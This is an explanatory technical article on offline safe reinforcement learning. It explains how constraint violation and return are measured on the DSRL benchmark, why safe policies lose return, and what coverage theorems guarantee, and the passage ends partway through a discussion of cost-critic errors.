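# Constraint violation and return in offline safe reinforcement learning: the trade-off, and what low violation rates show

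## What do "violation" and "return" mean in offline safe reinforcement learning?

Offline safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains a decision-making program from a fixed record of past behaviour. The program should do its task well while keeping a separately counted measure of harm under a set limit. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. In driving or robotics, the errors can damage equipment or injure people, so the offline version learns only from existing data.

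Published methods for offline safe reinforcement learning tend to fall into two groups. Some keep measured harm low on nearly every test task, but often achieve low return. Others achieve higher return but exceed the limit on harm. To judge how much of that gap in return is really due to safety, a reader has to know what "violation" and "return" measure, and "violation" has at least five meanings in the literature.

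### A car, its rewards and its costs

One example is a car in the driving simulator MetaDrive, which divides time into steps. At each step the car is in a state, which covers its position and speed, the road ahead and the surrounding traffic. In the version most researchers in this field use, the state is a list of 261 numbers. The car then takes an action, a pair of numbers that control steering and acceleration. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, usually a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible actions.

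After each action, the simulator moves the traffic forward one step and outputs a reward and a cost. The reward is high when the car makes progress. The cost is positive when something goes wrong and zero otherwise. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) lists three sources of cost for the driving tasks: collision, leaving the road and speeding. All three are combined into one signal, so an episode cost of 10 alone does not show whether the car ran slightly fast for a while or struck other vehicles.

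An episode is one drive from start to finish, and a trajectory is the full record of it. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and the episodic cost is the sum of the costs. Because cost is a separate signal with its own limit, designers don't have to decide in advance how many metres of progress a collision is worth. They would have to if they subtracted cost from reward and trained on the difference.

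In the offline setting, the learner trains on a table of past steps and never drives during training. Each row in the *DSRL* (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning) data holds an observation of the state, the action, the reward, the cost, the next observation, and two flags that mark whether the episode ended by itself or ran out of time. The behaviour policy is whatever produced the rows, and it may be a mixture of many drivers, good and bad. If none of them braked hard on a bend, the learner has to guess what doing so would cause. A dataset's coverage is how well it contains the situations and actions that a good safe policy would need.

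### The constrained objective

The usual mathematical frame is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Write $\tau$ for a trajectory, $R(\tau)$ for its return, $C(\tau)$ for its episodic cost and $\kappa$ for the cost limit. Liu and colleagues state the goal as

$$\text{maximise } J_R(\pi) \text{ over all policies } \pi \text{ with } J_C(\pi) \le \kappa ,$$

where $J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$ is the expected return of a policy $\pi$ and $J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[C(\tau)]$ is its expected cost. The learned policy should earn the highest expected return among policies whose expected cost is at most $\kappa$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over all the episodes that the policy might produce, since traffic differs from drive to drive and the policy may itself act at random. The constraint therefore binds the average drive and leaves any particular drive free to exceed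 $\kappa$. The same objective appears in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

Many methods optimise a slightly different quantity. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026), for instance, the expected-cost formulation multiplies the reward and cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1, and requires the learned policy to stay close to the behaviour policy. Discounting makes learning more stable but gives later events less weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision at step 300 counts about a twentieth as much as one at the start. *DSRL* scores policies on undiscounted sums, so a method can satisfy its training constraint and still violate the benchmark's.

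### Two scales

Rewards in a driving task and in a running task have different units, and researchers rescale both measurements before comparing methods. For return, Liu and colleagues use

$$R_{\text{normalised}} = \frac{R_\pi - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}},$$

where $R_\pi$ is the policy's measured return and $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest returns on record for the task. If the worst recorded drive earned 20 and the best 420, a policy that earns 260 scores 0.6. Some papers multiply by 100.

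This formula doesn't include cost. The drive that sets $r_{\max}$ may have been reckless, in which case no policy within the limit can reach 1, and a safe policy at 0.6 might already be close to the best available. Scores can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. On HalfCheetahVelocity, where a simulated two-legged runner should move forward without breaking a speed limit, the method BCQ-Lag scored 1.05 in the benchmark results, at more than 18 times the permitted cost. A related method, BEAR-Lag, scored −1.01 on the four-legged version of the task, far below the worst recorded run, but its cost was zero because a robot that fails to run doesn't break the speed limit.

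Cost gets a simpler treatment:

$$C_{\text{normalised}} = \frac{C_\pi + \epsilon}{\kappa + \epsilon}.$$

Here $C_\pi$ is the policy's mean episodic cost. The small number $\epsilon$ is zero unless the limit itself is zero, when it prevents division by zero, so in ordinary cases normalised cost is just mean cost divided by the limit. A value of 1 or less counts as safe. (With a limit of zero the result depends heavily on the choice of $\epsilon$. A mean cost of 1 becomes 2 if $\epsilon$ is 1 and 11 if $\epsilon$ is 0.1.)

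### Five things that go by the name of violation

In the most literal sense, a violation is a step at which the constraint fails. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) uses a function $h(s)$ that is positive in unsafe states, and sets the cost to 1 where $h(s) > 0$ and to 0 elsewhere. Episodic cost is then the number of violating steps. For the car, $h$ might be two metres minus the gap to the next vehicle. The binary cost ignores severity, so a gap of 1.9 metres and contact both have a cost of 1.

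*EpiFlow* (Tayal, Tayal and Prakash, 2026) measures safety by the total number of violations before an episode terminates. That count depends on how long the episode lasts. If the simulator stops when the car leaves the road, a car that runs off the road at step 40 has one violation, while a car that completes the route but speeds for 15 steps has 15.

A third meaning is the share of episodes whose cost exceeds the limit, which fits the term "episode violation rate" best. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) defines its violation rate this way but over training episodes, where it tracks harm done while a program learns by trial and error. Offline training has no such episodes, so the rate can only refer to test episodes run with the finished policy.

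The violation rate doesn't measure how far episodes exceed the cost budget. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests agents that adapt from one episode to the next without retraining. On a task with a simulated four-legged robot, one method exceeded its budget in 18.4 per cent of episodes and another in 35.6 per cent, but the excess cost, averaged over all episodes with compliant ones counted as zero, was about 2.2 for both. The averages match because the first method exceeded its budget about half as often but by about twice as much, roughly 12 per violating episode compared with 6 for the second.

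The fourth measure is mean cost relative to the limit, which is what normalised cost expresses and most benchmark tables report. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) is unusually explicit in defining "within budget" as a mean cost no higher than the budget. If 19 of the usual 20 test drives have a cost of 0 and one has a cost of 100, the mean is 5. With a limit of 10, the normalised cost is 0.5 and the policy counts as safe, even though one drive in 20 had a cost ten times the limit.

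The table sets that policy beside three others, all with a limit of 10 and 20 drives.

| Costs of the 20 drives | Mean cost | Normalised cost | Drives over the limit | Drives with any cost | Mean excess over the limit | Verdict on mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 at 0, one at 100 | 5 | 0.5 | 5% | 5% | 4.5 | safe |
| 20 at 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 0 | safe |
| 11 at 0, nine at 11 | 4.95 | 0.495 | 45% | 45% | 0.45 | safe |
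| 20 at 11 | 11 | 1.1 | 100% | 100% | 1 | unsafe |

The first three policies have almost the same normalised cost, but the differences between them would matter a lot to a passenger. The third is close to the worst case. Because cost is never negative, Markov's inequality implies that the share of episodes with cost at or above $\kappa$ is at most the expected cost divided by $\kappa$. If the true normalised cost is 0.5, at most half of all episodes can exceed the limit, but any share below half is possible. The mean alone guarantees that at most 5 per cent of episodes exceed the limit only if the normalised cost is 0.05 or lower.

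The last usage counts tasks rather than episodes, and gives the share of benchmark tasks on which a method's mean cost is within the limit. BC-Safe is a simple method that imitates only recorded trajectories whose cost was within the limit. In the results table of Liu and colleagues, its normalised cost is at most 1 on 31 of 38 tasks, by this report's count. The seven exceptions include a circling task at 3.38 and a driving task at 3.25, though the average for each of the three task suites is below 1. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) mixed these levels in the preprint of the same work when they wrote that BC-Safe keeps cost below the threshold "across all tasks", although the preprint's table has the same seven exceptions.

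### A limit on the average, or safety in every state

The differences above come from measurement, but researchers also disagree about what the constraint should require. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) argue in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the field is hard to understand partly because researchers formulate constraints in many different ways.

A limit on a sum is sometimes the natural choice. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose total energy use must stay below the charge in its battery until it reaches a charging station. Failure depends on the total, not on any single step. But a limit on the expected total fits this case poorly, because a car that meets it may still run flat on some trips. The same work describes a probabilistic constraint, which directly limits the episode violation rate by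 requiring the chance of the total exceeding a threshold to be below a chosen value.

Collisions are another matter. A driver with a budget of ten collisions per trip is not safe in any ordinary sense, and for such cases researchers ask for state-wise safety, meaning that no visited state violates the constraint. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider constraints of this type essential for autonomous driving and robot manipulation. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, express the risk from a starting state $s$ as

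$$V_h^{\pi}(s) = \Pr\left(\exists\, t \ge 0 : \bar c(s_t) > 0 \mid s_0 = s\right),$$

the probability that a policy $\pi$ ever reaches a state with positive cost. State-wise safety asks for this to be zero. It can be zero only from a feasible state, one from which some policy can avoid every future violation. A car heading for a wall at full speed has not crashed yet, but if it can no longer stop or turn in time its state is already infeasible.

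A per-episode cost limit and a state-wise constraint can rank policies in opposite orders. The expected-cost constraint treats the policy with one terrible drive in 20 and the policy with a cost of 5 on every drive as equal. If every episode must stay under a cost of 10, the second policy is better. Under the state-wise constraint, the first is better because it had no violations on 19 of its 20 drives, whereas the second had violations on every drive.

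The average-cost and state-wise constraints coincide when the cost limit is zero. An average of non-negative numbers is zero only if practically all of them are, so requiring an expected cost of exactly zero means requiring no violations. Wang and Zhang take this as their objective, but their main claim about benchmark safety uses the older average-cost measure. They report that their method meets the average cost constraint on every task and has the lowest average cost of the methods compared. Tayal and colleagues also train for hard state-wise safety with no cost limit, then apply a limit of 10 only to report results in the standard format, where a mean of nine violations per episode would still pass. Passing the benchmark therefore doesn't show that a method meets the stricter objective it was trained for.

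### The benchmark behind the numbers

Most of the evidence in this field comes from DSRL, which Liu and colleagues built because existing offline datasets had no safety constraints. Its 38 tasks come from three simulation suites, and each task has its own dataset.

| Suite | Tasks | What the agent does | Maximum steps per episode | Recorded trajectories | Cost limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 21 | 16 navigation tasks (reach goals, press buttons, push objects, circle) for a point robot or a car; five running tasks with a speed limit | 500 or 1,000 | 51,709 | 20, 40, 80 |
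| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 8 | Run or circle, as a ball, car, drone or four-legged robot | 100 to 500 | 14,498 | 10, 20, 40 |
| MetaDrive | 9 | Drive on easy, medium or hard roads in sparse, average or dense traffic | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10, 20, 40 |

To generate the data for the robot tasks, the team trained seven safe reinforcement learning algorithms by trial and error in the simulators. They gradually raised or lowered the cost limit during training so that the resulting agents ranged from cautious to careless. They also kept a minimum level of randomness in the agents' actions to make the recorded behaviour more varied. For MetaDrive, they used a conventional driver model with adjustable aggressiveness.

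The team then merged the trajectories and applied a density filter. The filter plots each trajectory as a dot, with its episodic cost on the horizontal axis and its return on the vertical, and discards surplus dots where many crowd together. The remaining dots cover the plane broadly, from cautious drives at the lower left to fast, high-cost ones at the upper right. This is useful for research because the data include examples near almost any cost limit one might choose, but a log from a real fleet of cars would contain far more ordinary drives than odd ones. Each dot also represents a single episode, so it gives little information about the policy behind it. In a navigation task with random starting positions, for example, a lucky start with a clear path to the goal can give a high return at zero cost.

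The evaluation rules, like the field at large, are stricter in wording than in measurement. Liu and colleagues' first requirement for an algorithm is that the agent "must not violate any safety constraints", but they score this by normalised cost, which allows violations up to a mean of $\kappa$.

Their protocol tests each method on each task at three cost limits, with three training runs per limit using different random seeds and 20 test episodes per run, so each figure in their main table is a mean over 180 episodes. All but one of the methods in the original comparison must be retrained for each limit, so the 180 episodes usually come from nine different policies, and a method can exceed the tightest limit and still average below 1. The limits also vary in strictness. In the car-running task of Bullet-Safety-Gym, the highest-cost recorded trajectory has a cost of 40, so nothing in the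 dataset violates the loosest limit.

Although the rest of the procedure was offline, the team tuned each method's settings by running candidate policies in the simulator, to see what the methods could do at their best. Someone with only a dataset of real drives could not tune this way without taking the risks that offline learning is meant to avoid.

Later work keeps the datasets and the pass mark of 1 but often changes the cost limits and the evaluation setup. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests on the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks with a single limit of 5, three training runs and 20 episodes each. Tayal and colleagues start every method from the same 500 randomly chosen safe states and use five training runs. *Certified Safety Curation* covers fifteen tasks with budgets of 20 or 25. The same normalised cost can therefore mean different things in different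 papers. For example, a policy whose mean episodic cost on a Bullet-Safety-Gym task is 8, whatever the limit, has a normalised cost of 1.6 with a limit of 5 and fails. With a limit of 10 it scores 0.8 and passes, and averaged over the original limits of 10, 20 and 40 it scores 0.47.

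## Does staying within a cost limit have to lower return?

A cost limit lowers the best attainable return only if the best policy without a limit would exceed it, and sometimes it would not. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, tested a simulated agent that crosses a frozen lake with holes in the ice. They recorded 5,000 trips by a walker that followed the shortest path with some random missteps, then used those trips to train a policy that was meant to fall into a hole on at most 10 per cent of trips. The learned policy stayed within that limit and did as well on the main task as a program trained by trial and error with no limit. Avoiding holes also improves return in this task, because a trip that ends in a hole never reaches the goal.

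In driving tasks, progress earns reward and speeding incurs cost, so a tight enough cost limit lowers the highest return a policy can achieve. The size of that reduction depends on the task, and a policy's return can also fall short for reasons unrelated to safety.

### The best return at each limit

Write $F(\kappa)$ for the highest expected return of any policy whose expected cost is at most $\kappa$:

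$$F(\kappa) = \max_{\pi \,:\, J_C(\pi) \le \kappa} J_R(\pi).$$

The plot of this function against $\kappa$ is the return-cost frontier. It never falls as the limit loosens, because every policy that meets a limit of 10 also meets a limit of 20. The frontier is flat once $\kappa$ reaches the cost of the best unconstrained policy.

Suppose an episode consists of a single choice between a fast action, with return 10 and cost 2, and a careful one, with return 6 and cost 0. A policy that picks the fast action with probability $p$ has expected return $6 + 4p$ and expected cost $2p$. If expected cost is limited to 1, the best choice is $p = 1/2$, which gives an expected return of 8. If no violations are allowed, $p$ must be 0 and the return is 6. If the limit is 2 or more, the policy can always pick the fast action, so the limit does not lower its return.

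The optimal policy at a limit of 1 exceeds that limit in half of its episodes, because the fast action always has a cost of 2. The policy's normalised cost is exactly 1, so it would pass the benchmark's test. If every episode had to stay within the limit, only the careful action would qualify, and the return given up for safety would double from 2 to 4.

Without randomisation, the frontier in this example is 6 for every limit below 2 and 10 for every limit from 2 up. Randomising replaces that step with a straight line, and it can be used in any task. If a coin toss before each episode chooses between the best policy for a limit of 10 and the best for a limit of 20, the mixture has an expected cost of at most 15 and earns the average of the two returns. $F(15)$ is therefore at least halfway between $F(10)$ and $F(20)$. The same argument applies to any two limits, so $F$ is concave, which means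 that each extra unit of permitted cost adds at most as much return as the unit before it. Le and colleagues use such mixtures, drawing one policy at the start of an episode and following it to the end.

Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, start from a formulation that needs no coin toss before the episode. The occupancy measure $\mu^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted share of time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. Expected discounted return and cost are both weighted sums of these shares, and the conditions for some policy to produce a given set of shares are linear equations. Finding the best policy within the cost limit is therefore a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. The resulting policy may choose its action at random in each state.

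### The multiplier as a price

The standard way to handle the constraint is to charge for cost. With a price $\lambda \ge 0$, called the Lagrange multiplier, the learner maximises

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda \,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - \kappa\bigr).$$

At the right multiplier $\lambda^*$, the best policy within the limit also maximises this expression. $\lambda^*$ is the slope of the frontier at $\kappa$, which is the return gained per unit of extra permitted cost. In the two-action example, $\lambda^*$ is 2 for any limit between 0 and 2, because the return rises from 6 to 10 over that range. For limits above 2, $\lambda^*$ is zero.

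The correct value of $\lambda$ does not by itself produce the correct policy. At $\lambda = 2$ the fast action is worth $10 - 2 \times 2 = 6$, the same as the careful one, so the half-and-half mixture scores no better than either action alone. At 2.01 the learner always chooses the careful action, and at 1.99 it always chooses the fast one. Le and colleagues found this sensitivity in a simulated racing game with limits on braking and on distance from the centre of the lane. Policies trained once at a fixed set of $\lambda$ values changed abruptly from one value to the next, and a baseline that used the same values as their own method drove well but did not satisfy the limits acceptably. Many algorithms therefore adjust $\lambda$ during training.

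The rate at which return falls as the limit tightens, $\lambda^*$, can be very high when the limit is close to the lowest achievable cost. Ko and colleagues prove that if some policy satisfies the constraint with a margin of $\varphi$, then $\lambda^*$ is at most $1/\varphi$, with return and cost scaled to averages between 0 and 1. The bound holds because the best achievable return is a concave function of the limit. Return can rise by at most 1 as the limit moves from $\kappa - \varphi$ to $\kappa$, and concavity means the slope at $\kappa$ can't exceed the average slope over that interval.

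Most of the theory in this field assumes that such a margin exists, which is known as Slater's condition. The condition fails when the limit is zero, because cost is never negative and so no policy can have a cost below the limit. Le and colleagues and Ko and colleagues both suggest raising the limit slightly in such cases. This is harmless for an energy budget, but it changes a rule against all collisions into one that allows some.

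### What a wrong cost estimate does

An offline learner has to estimate the true cost of the fast action from data. The table shows what happens at a limit of 1 if the learner treats its estimate as correct and chooses a policy whose estimated cost equals the limit.

| Estimated cost of the fast action | Share of fast episodes | Return | True mean cost | Episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
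| 1 (too low) | 1 | 10 | 2 | 100% |
| 2 (correct) | 1/2 | 8 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 (too high) | 1/3 | 7.33 | 0.67 | 33% |

Errors of the same size in the cost estimate have different effects. Overestimating the cost by 1 lowers the return by 0.67, while underestimating it by 1 raises the return by 2 and doubles the true cost. A learner that underestimates the cost looks better than the optimal policy on a chart of returns.

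The 0.67 is the unused budget, a third of a unit of cost, multiplied by the 2 units of return that each extra unit of cost would allow. This helps in reading benchmark tables, where many methods have normalised costs far below 1 and so leave much of their budget unused. Unused budget means lost return only if the frontier still slopes upward at the cost limit. On the frozen lake, an agent that never fell into a hole would have used none of its budget and lost no return.

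### Four sources of a return gap

When a safe policy earns less than an unsafe one, the limit itself may explain only part of the difference. Let $F(\infty)$ be the best return with no limit, and $F_D(\kappa)$ the best return within the limit among policies whose states and actions the data cover. Let $F_P(\kappa)$ be the best return among those covered policies that also pass the learner's cost estimate, and $\hat\pi$ the policy that comes out of training. Then

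$$F(\infty) - J_R(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{F(\infty) - F(\kappa)}_{\text{constraint}} + \underbrace{F(\kappa) - F_D(\kappa)}_{\text{coverage}} + \underbrace{F_D(\kappa) - F_P(\kappa)}_{\text{pessimism}} + \underbrace{F_P(\kappa) - J_R(\hat\pi)}_{\text{extraction}} .$$

The constraint term is the return that no policy within the cost limit can earn. The coverage term is the return lost because good safe behaviour is missing from the data, the pessimism term is the loss from cost estimates that are too high, and the extraction term is the loss from errors in turning value estimates into a policy. Data can cover a policy more or less well, so the boundary between the coverage and pessimism terms depends on how thin the data can be before a policy counts as uncovered.

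Three learners in the two-action task, again with a limit of 1, show why the final return can't separate these causes.

| Learner | Constraint | Coverage | Pessimism | Extraction | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The data contain only careful episodes | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Estimates the fast action's cost as 3, then always takes the action it rates most likely | 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 6 |
| Estimates the fast action's cost as 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 10 |

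The first two learners earn the same return at zero cost, but only the second could improve without new data. The third learner's policy violates the constraint, so its pessimism term is negative and cancels the loss in return from the constraint.

A better method can't reduce the constraint term while the limit is fixed. On a benchmark, $F(\kappa)$ is unknown, so the size of the term is unknown too.

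Reducing the coverage term usually requires better data. *OASIS* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of poor dataset. A tempting dataset comes from a policy that has a higher return than the best safe policy and therefore exceeds the cost limit. A conservative dataset comes from a policy with both lower return and lower cost than the best safe policy. Many offline methods keep the learned policy close to the recorded behaviour to avoid actions whose effects are unknown. This leads to violations when the data is tempting and to low return when it is conservative.

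Yao and colleagues bound the difference in discounted cost between the learned policy and the optimal one by

$$\frac{2\,C_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\Bigl( D_{\mathrm{TV}}(d^{\mathcal D}, d^*) + \mathbb{E}_{d^*}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi, \pi^*)\bigr] \Bigr),$$

where $C_{\max}$ is the largest cost of a single step. The total variation distance $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the share of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into another. It appears once for the states in the data against those the optimal policy $\pi^*$ visits, and once for the actions the two policies choose. With $C_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor in front is 200, so a mismatch of 5 per cent in the states alone permits a cost difference of 10. At a mismatch of 50 per cent the bound reaches 100, the largest discounted cost possible, and excludes nothing. It shows that a mismatch can do harm, but not how much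 harm it does in a given task.

In their experiments, giving more weight to safe, rewarding trajectories worked when the dataset had full coverage, but not when it contained only tempting data, because the necessary examples were missing. They then trained a diffusion model, which generates new data by gradually removing noise, to produce trajectories with a chosen return and cost by joining pieces of imperfect ones. Learned models also supplied the actions, rewards and costs in the generated data. The results suggest that such a method can recover part of the coverage term if these models are accurate for combinations missing from the original dataset.

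Pessimism is partly a response to limited data. If statistical error could push the true cost above the estimate by as much as $\varepsilon$, a cautious learner can train for a limit of $\kappa - \varepsilon$ instead of $\kappa$. Because the frontier is concave, this lowers return by at least $\lambda^*\varepsilon$. In the two-action example, a margin of 0.1 lowers return by 0.2. More data or a more accurate cost critic would allow a smaller margin, but with a finite dataset some loss remains because the true cost is not known exactly. Limited data does not justify a cost estimate that is high for other reasons, such as poor training of the network.

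Extraction losses are the most clearly avoidable. Some methods first learn a weight for each recorded action, based on how much more often a good policy would take it, and then extract a policy by imitating the data in proportion to those weights. Ko and colleagues construct a task with two states and two actions in which the learner must choose between a policy with a return of 1/2 and one with a return of 1/14. For a dataset of any size, they give weights that would yield the better policy if the data distribution were known, but imitation on the sampled data selects the worse one at least a quarter of the time. The loss therefore comes from the imitation step rather than the weights.

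They also compared their own method, which learns the policy directly, with a variant that extracts it afterwards. Over eight robot tasks from Bullet-Safety-Gym, the direct version averaged a normalised return of 0.30 and a normalised cost of 0.30, while the variant averaged a return of −0.22 and a cost of 1.96. This difference probably overstates the effect of extraction, because the two versions also optimise different objectives. On both tasks with a four-legged robot, the variant had a higher return than the direct version and stayed within the cost limit.

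### What coverage theorems prove

Theorists measure coverage with a ratio called the concentrability coefficient,

$$C^\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{\mu^\pi(s,a)}{\mu_D(s,a)},$$

where $\mu_D$ is the distribution of states and actions in the data. If a good driver spends 10 per cent of the time braking on bends and only 1 per cent of the rows show this, the coefficient is at least 10. Full coverage means that the ratio is bounded for every policy the learner might consider, and partial coverage that it is bounded for one good policy.

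Le and colleagues proved the early result for full coverage. Their algorithm alternates between finding the best policy for the current penalty weight on cost and updating that weight. Each round, it estimates the new policy's return and cost from the data. They assume that the data cover the states and actions that any sequence of policies might reach, and that the family of functions used for estimation is rich enough to represent each step of the calculation. The learned policy then has nearly optimal return and approximately satisfies each constraint. The number of samples needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so four times as much data halves the error. Without the coverage assumption, the number of samples can grow exponentially, as in their example of a task that works like a combination lock.

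Requiring full coverage is awkward for safe learning because it would mean collecting data from every dangerous state and action, as Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They list the method of *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) as having this requirement. Primal-dual methods search for the policy together with the Lagrange multiplier, which is the weight placed on cost. To update the multiplier, the algorithm must know whether the current policy exceeds the cost limit, and the policies it tries may behave in ways the data don't cover. Wei and colleagues conjectured that no primal-dual method could avoid the full-coverage requirement, citing a result that coverage of a single policy is not enough for offline two-player games.

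Their own method replaces the adjustable penalty with a large fixed penalty $\lambda$, applied only to cost above that of a reference policy. It also trains the critics pessimistically, choosing low reward estimates and high cost estimates among those that fit the data. If the data cover the reference policy, the learned policy matches the reference policy's return up to an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$ with $N$ samples. Its cost can exceed the reference policy's by an error of the same order plus $V_{\max}/\lambda$, where $V_{\max} = 1/(1-\gamma)$. For $\gamma = 0.99$, limiting $V_{\max}/\lambda$ to 0.01 per step requires a penalty of at least 10,000.

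The behaviour policy always qualifies as a reference, since the data cover it by definition. Wei and colleagues can therefore guarantee a policy about as good as the recorded behaviour in both return and cost, for a wide range of settings. However, the guarantee limits cost only relative to the reference, so if the recorded drivers exceeded the limit, the new policy may exceed it too.

Later primal-dual results count against the conjecture. Hong and Tewari (2024), in *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs*, study tasks whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features. When the data cover only an optimal policy, their algorithm needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal. They also extend it to tasks with constraints. Ko and colleagues then removed the linear assumption. Their algorithm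 optimises over occupancy measures, so it does not need an accurate cost estimate for every policy it tries.

| Work | What the data must cover | Main further assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | everything that any sequence of policies could reach | functions rich enough for every step of the calculation; a safety margin | near-optimal return and approximate compliance; samples of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
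| Wei and colleagues | the reference policy | functions that approximate the values of every candidate policy | close to the reference in return and cost; error of order $1/\sqrt{N}$, plus $V_{\max}/\lambda$ in cost |
| Hong and Tewari | an optimal policy | linear rewards and transitions with known features | near-optimal return; samples of order $1/\varepsilon^2$; extended to constraints |
| Ko and colleagues | an optimal safe policy, with a known bound $C^*$ on the ratio | functions that include the values of every candidate policy; a safety margin | near-optimal return and near-compliance; error of order $C^*/\sqrt{n}$ |

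In the result of Ko and colleagues, the error grows in proportion to $C^*$ and shrinks with the square root of the number of samples $n$. If the data cover the best safe policy ten times more thinly, the same accuracy requires a hundred times as many samples. The method needs less from the data partly because it assumes more about the functions it uses. If all we know is that these functions can represent the optimal solution, the algorithm may return a wrong one. In an example with five states, a solution that passes all the algorithm's tests yields a policy worth 5/8 of the best, although the best was available. Ko and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the functions include the value of every candidate policy. They call this assumption strong, and nobody can check it for a neural network.

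Wei and colleagues describe their algorithm as computationally efficient. Ko and colleagues also dispute this, classifying the algorithm as inefficient because it contains a min-max problem (one quantity must be minimised while another is maximised) that is intractable for general functions.

*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* has a more modular theorem, which allows any offline method to serve as the policy-learning step. The final error is that method's error plus the average error from adjusting the penalty weight on cost, and this second term vanishes over many rounds. The offline error is typically of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ under good coverage. But each penalty weight defines a different optimal policy, and at a weight of zero the optimal policy ignores cost entirely, so data that cover only the best safe policy might not suffice for every round.

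All these theorems concern expected discounted cost, so the two-action policy that exceeds the limit in half its episodes would still satisfy their guarantees. In several cases, the guarantee also applies to a mixture of all the policies produced during training, so a car that draws one policy and keeps it could have an average cost above the limit. Le and colleagues suggest selecting a single policy by its estimated return and cost, but safety then depends on those estimates again.

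A guarantee for large datasets also doesn't ensure good results on a particular one. In the comparison by Ko and colleagues, their method was the only one whose mean cost stayed within the limit on all eight tasks, and its return averaged 0.30. BC-Safe, which imitates the safe trajectories in the same datasets, averaged a return of 0.52 at a normalised cost of 0.82. BC-Safe may have exceeded the limit on some tasks, but its averages suggest that a better method could recover much of the 0.22 difference with the same data and cost limit.

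## Why do penalties on estimated cost produce both risky and timid policies?

A common way to build a safe offline learner is to take a method that already learns from fixed data and add a penalty on predicted cost. The prediction comes from a cost critic, a neural network that estimates how much discounted cost will follow if the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. A reward critic does the same for reward. Training moves each critic towards the recorded signal plus its own estimate for the next state $s'$:

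$$Q_r(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\bigl[Q_r(s',a')\bigr], \qquad Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow c + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\bigl[Q_c(s',a')\bigr].$$

The new policy chooses the next action $a'$, so both estimates can depend on values for actions missing from the dataset, and the data cannot correct errors in those values.

### A penalty that adjusts during training

BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag train a policy to maximise $Q_r - \lambda Q_c$, where $\lambda$ is the price on cost from the previous section. They adjust the price as training proceeds. In its simplest form the update is

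$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat C - \kappa)\},$$

where $\hat C$ is the estimated cost of the current policy and $\eta$ is a small step size. The price rises while estimated cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. The versions that Liu and colleagues tested on DSRL use a PID controller, a device from control engineering. It sets $\lambda$ from the present excess over the limit, the accumulated past excess and the latest change, with weights of 0.1, 0.003 and 0.001.

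The two methods differ in how they keep the policy near the data. BCQ trains a generative model to propose actions like the recorded ones and allows only small adjustments to them. BEAR penalises a statistical distance between the policy's actions and the recorded actions. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that staying close to the data can conflict with the cost limit when the data include unsafe behaviour. In their tests, BEAR-Lag's multipliers for cost and for distance from the data rose alternately, and together they outweighed the reward estimates. BCQ-Lag did better, but its learning curves also zigzagged.

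### Why an error in the cost critic does more harm

A reward critic only has to rank actions correctly, so overestimating every action by 3 doesn't change which one the learner picks. A cost critic's estimates must also be accurate in absolute terms, because the learner compares them with a fixed limit. Suppose the limit is 10 and a car can drive slowly, at medium speed or fast, with true future costs of 8, 9.5 and 12. Faster driving earns more reward, so the learner picks the fastest option whose estimated cost is within the limit.

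| Cost critic | Estimates (slow, medium, fast) | Options within the limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8, 9.5, 12 | slow, medium | drives at medium speed |
| 3 too low | 5, 6.5, 9 | all | drives fast, at a true cost of 12 |
| 3 too high | 11, 12.5, 15 | none | has no permitted option |

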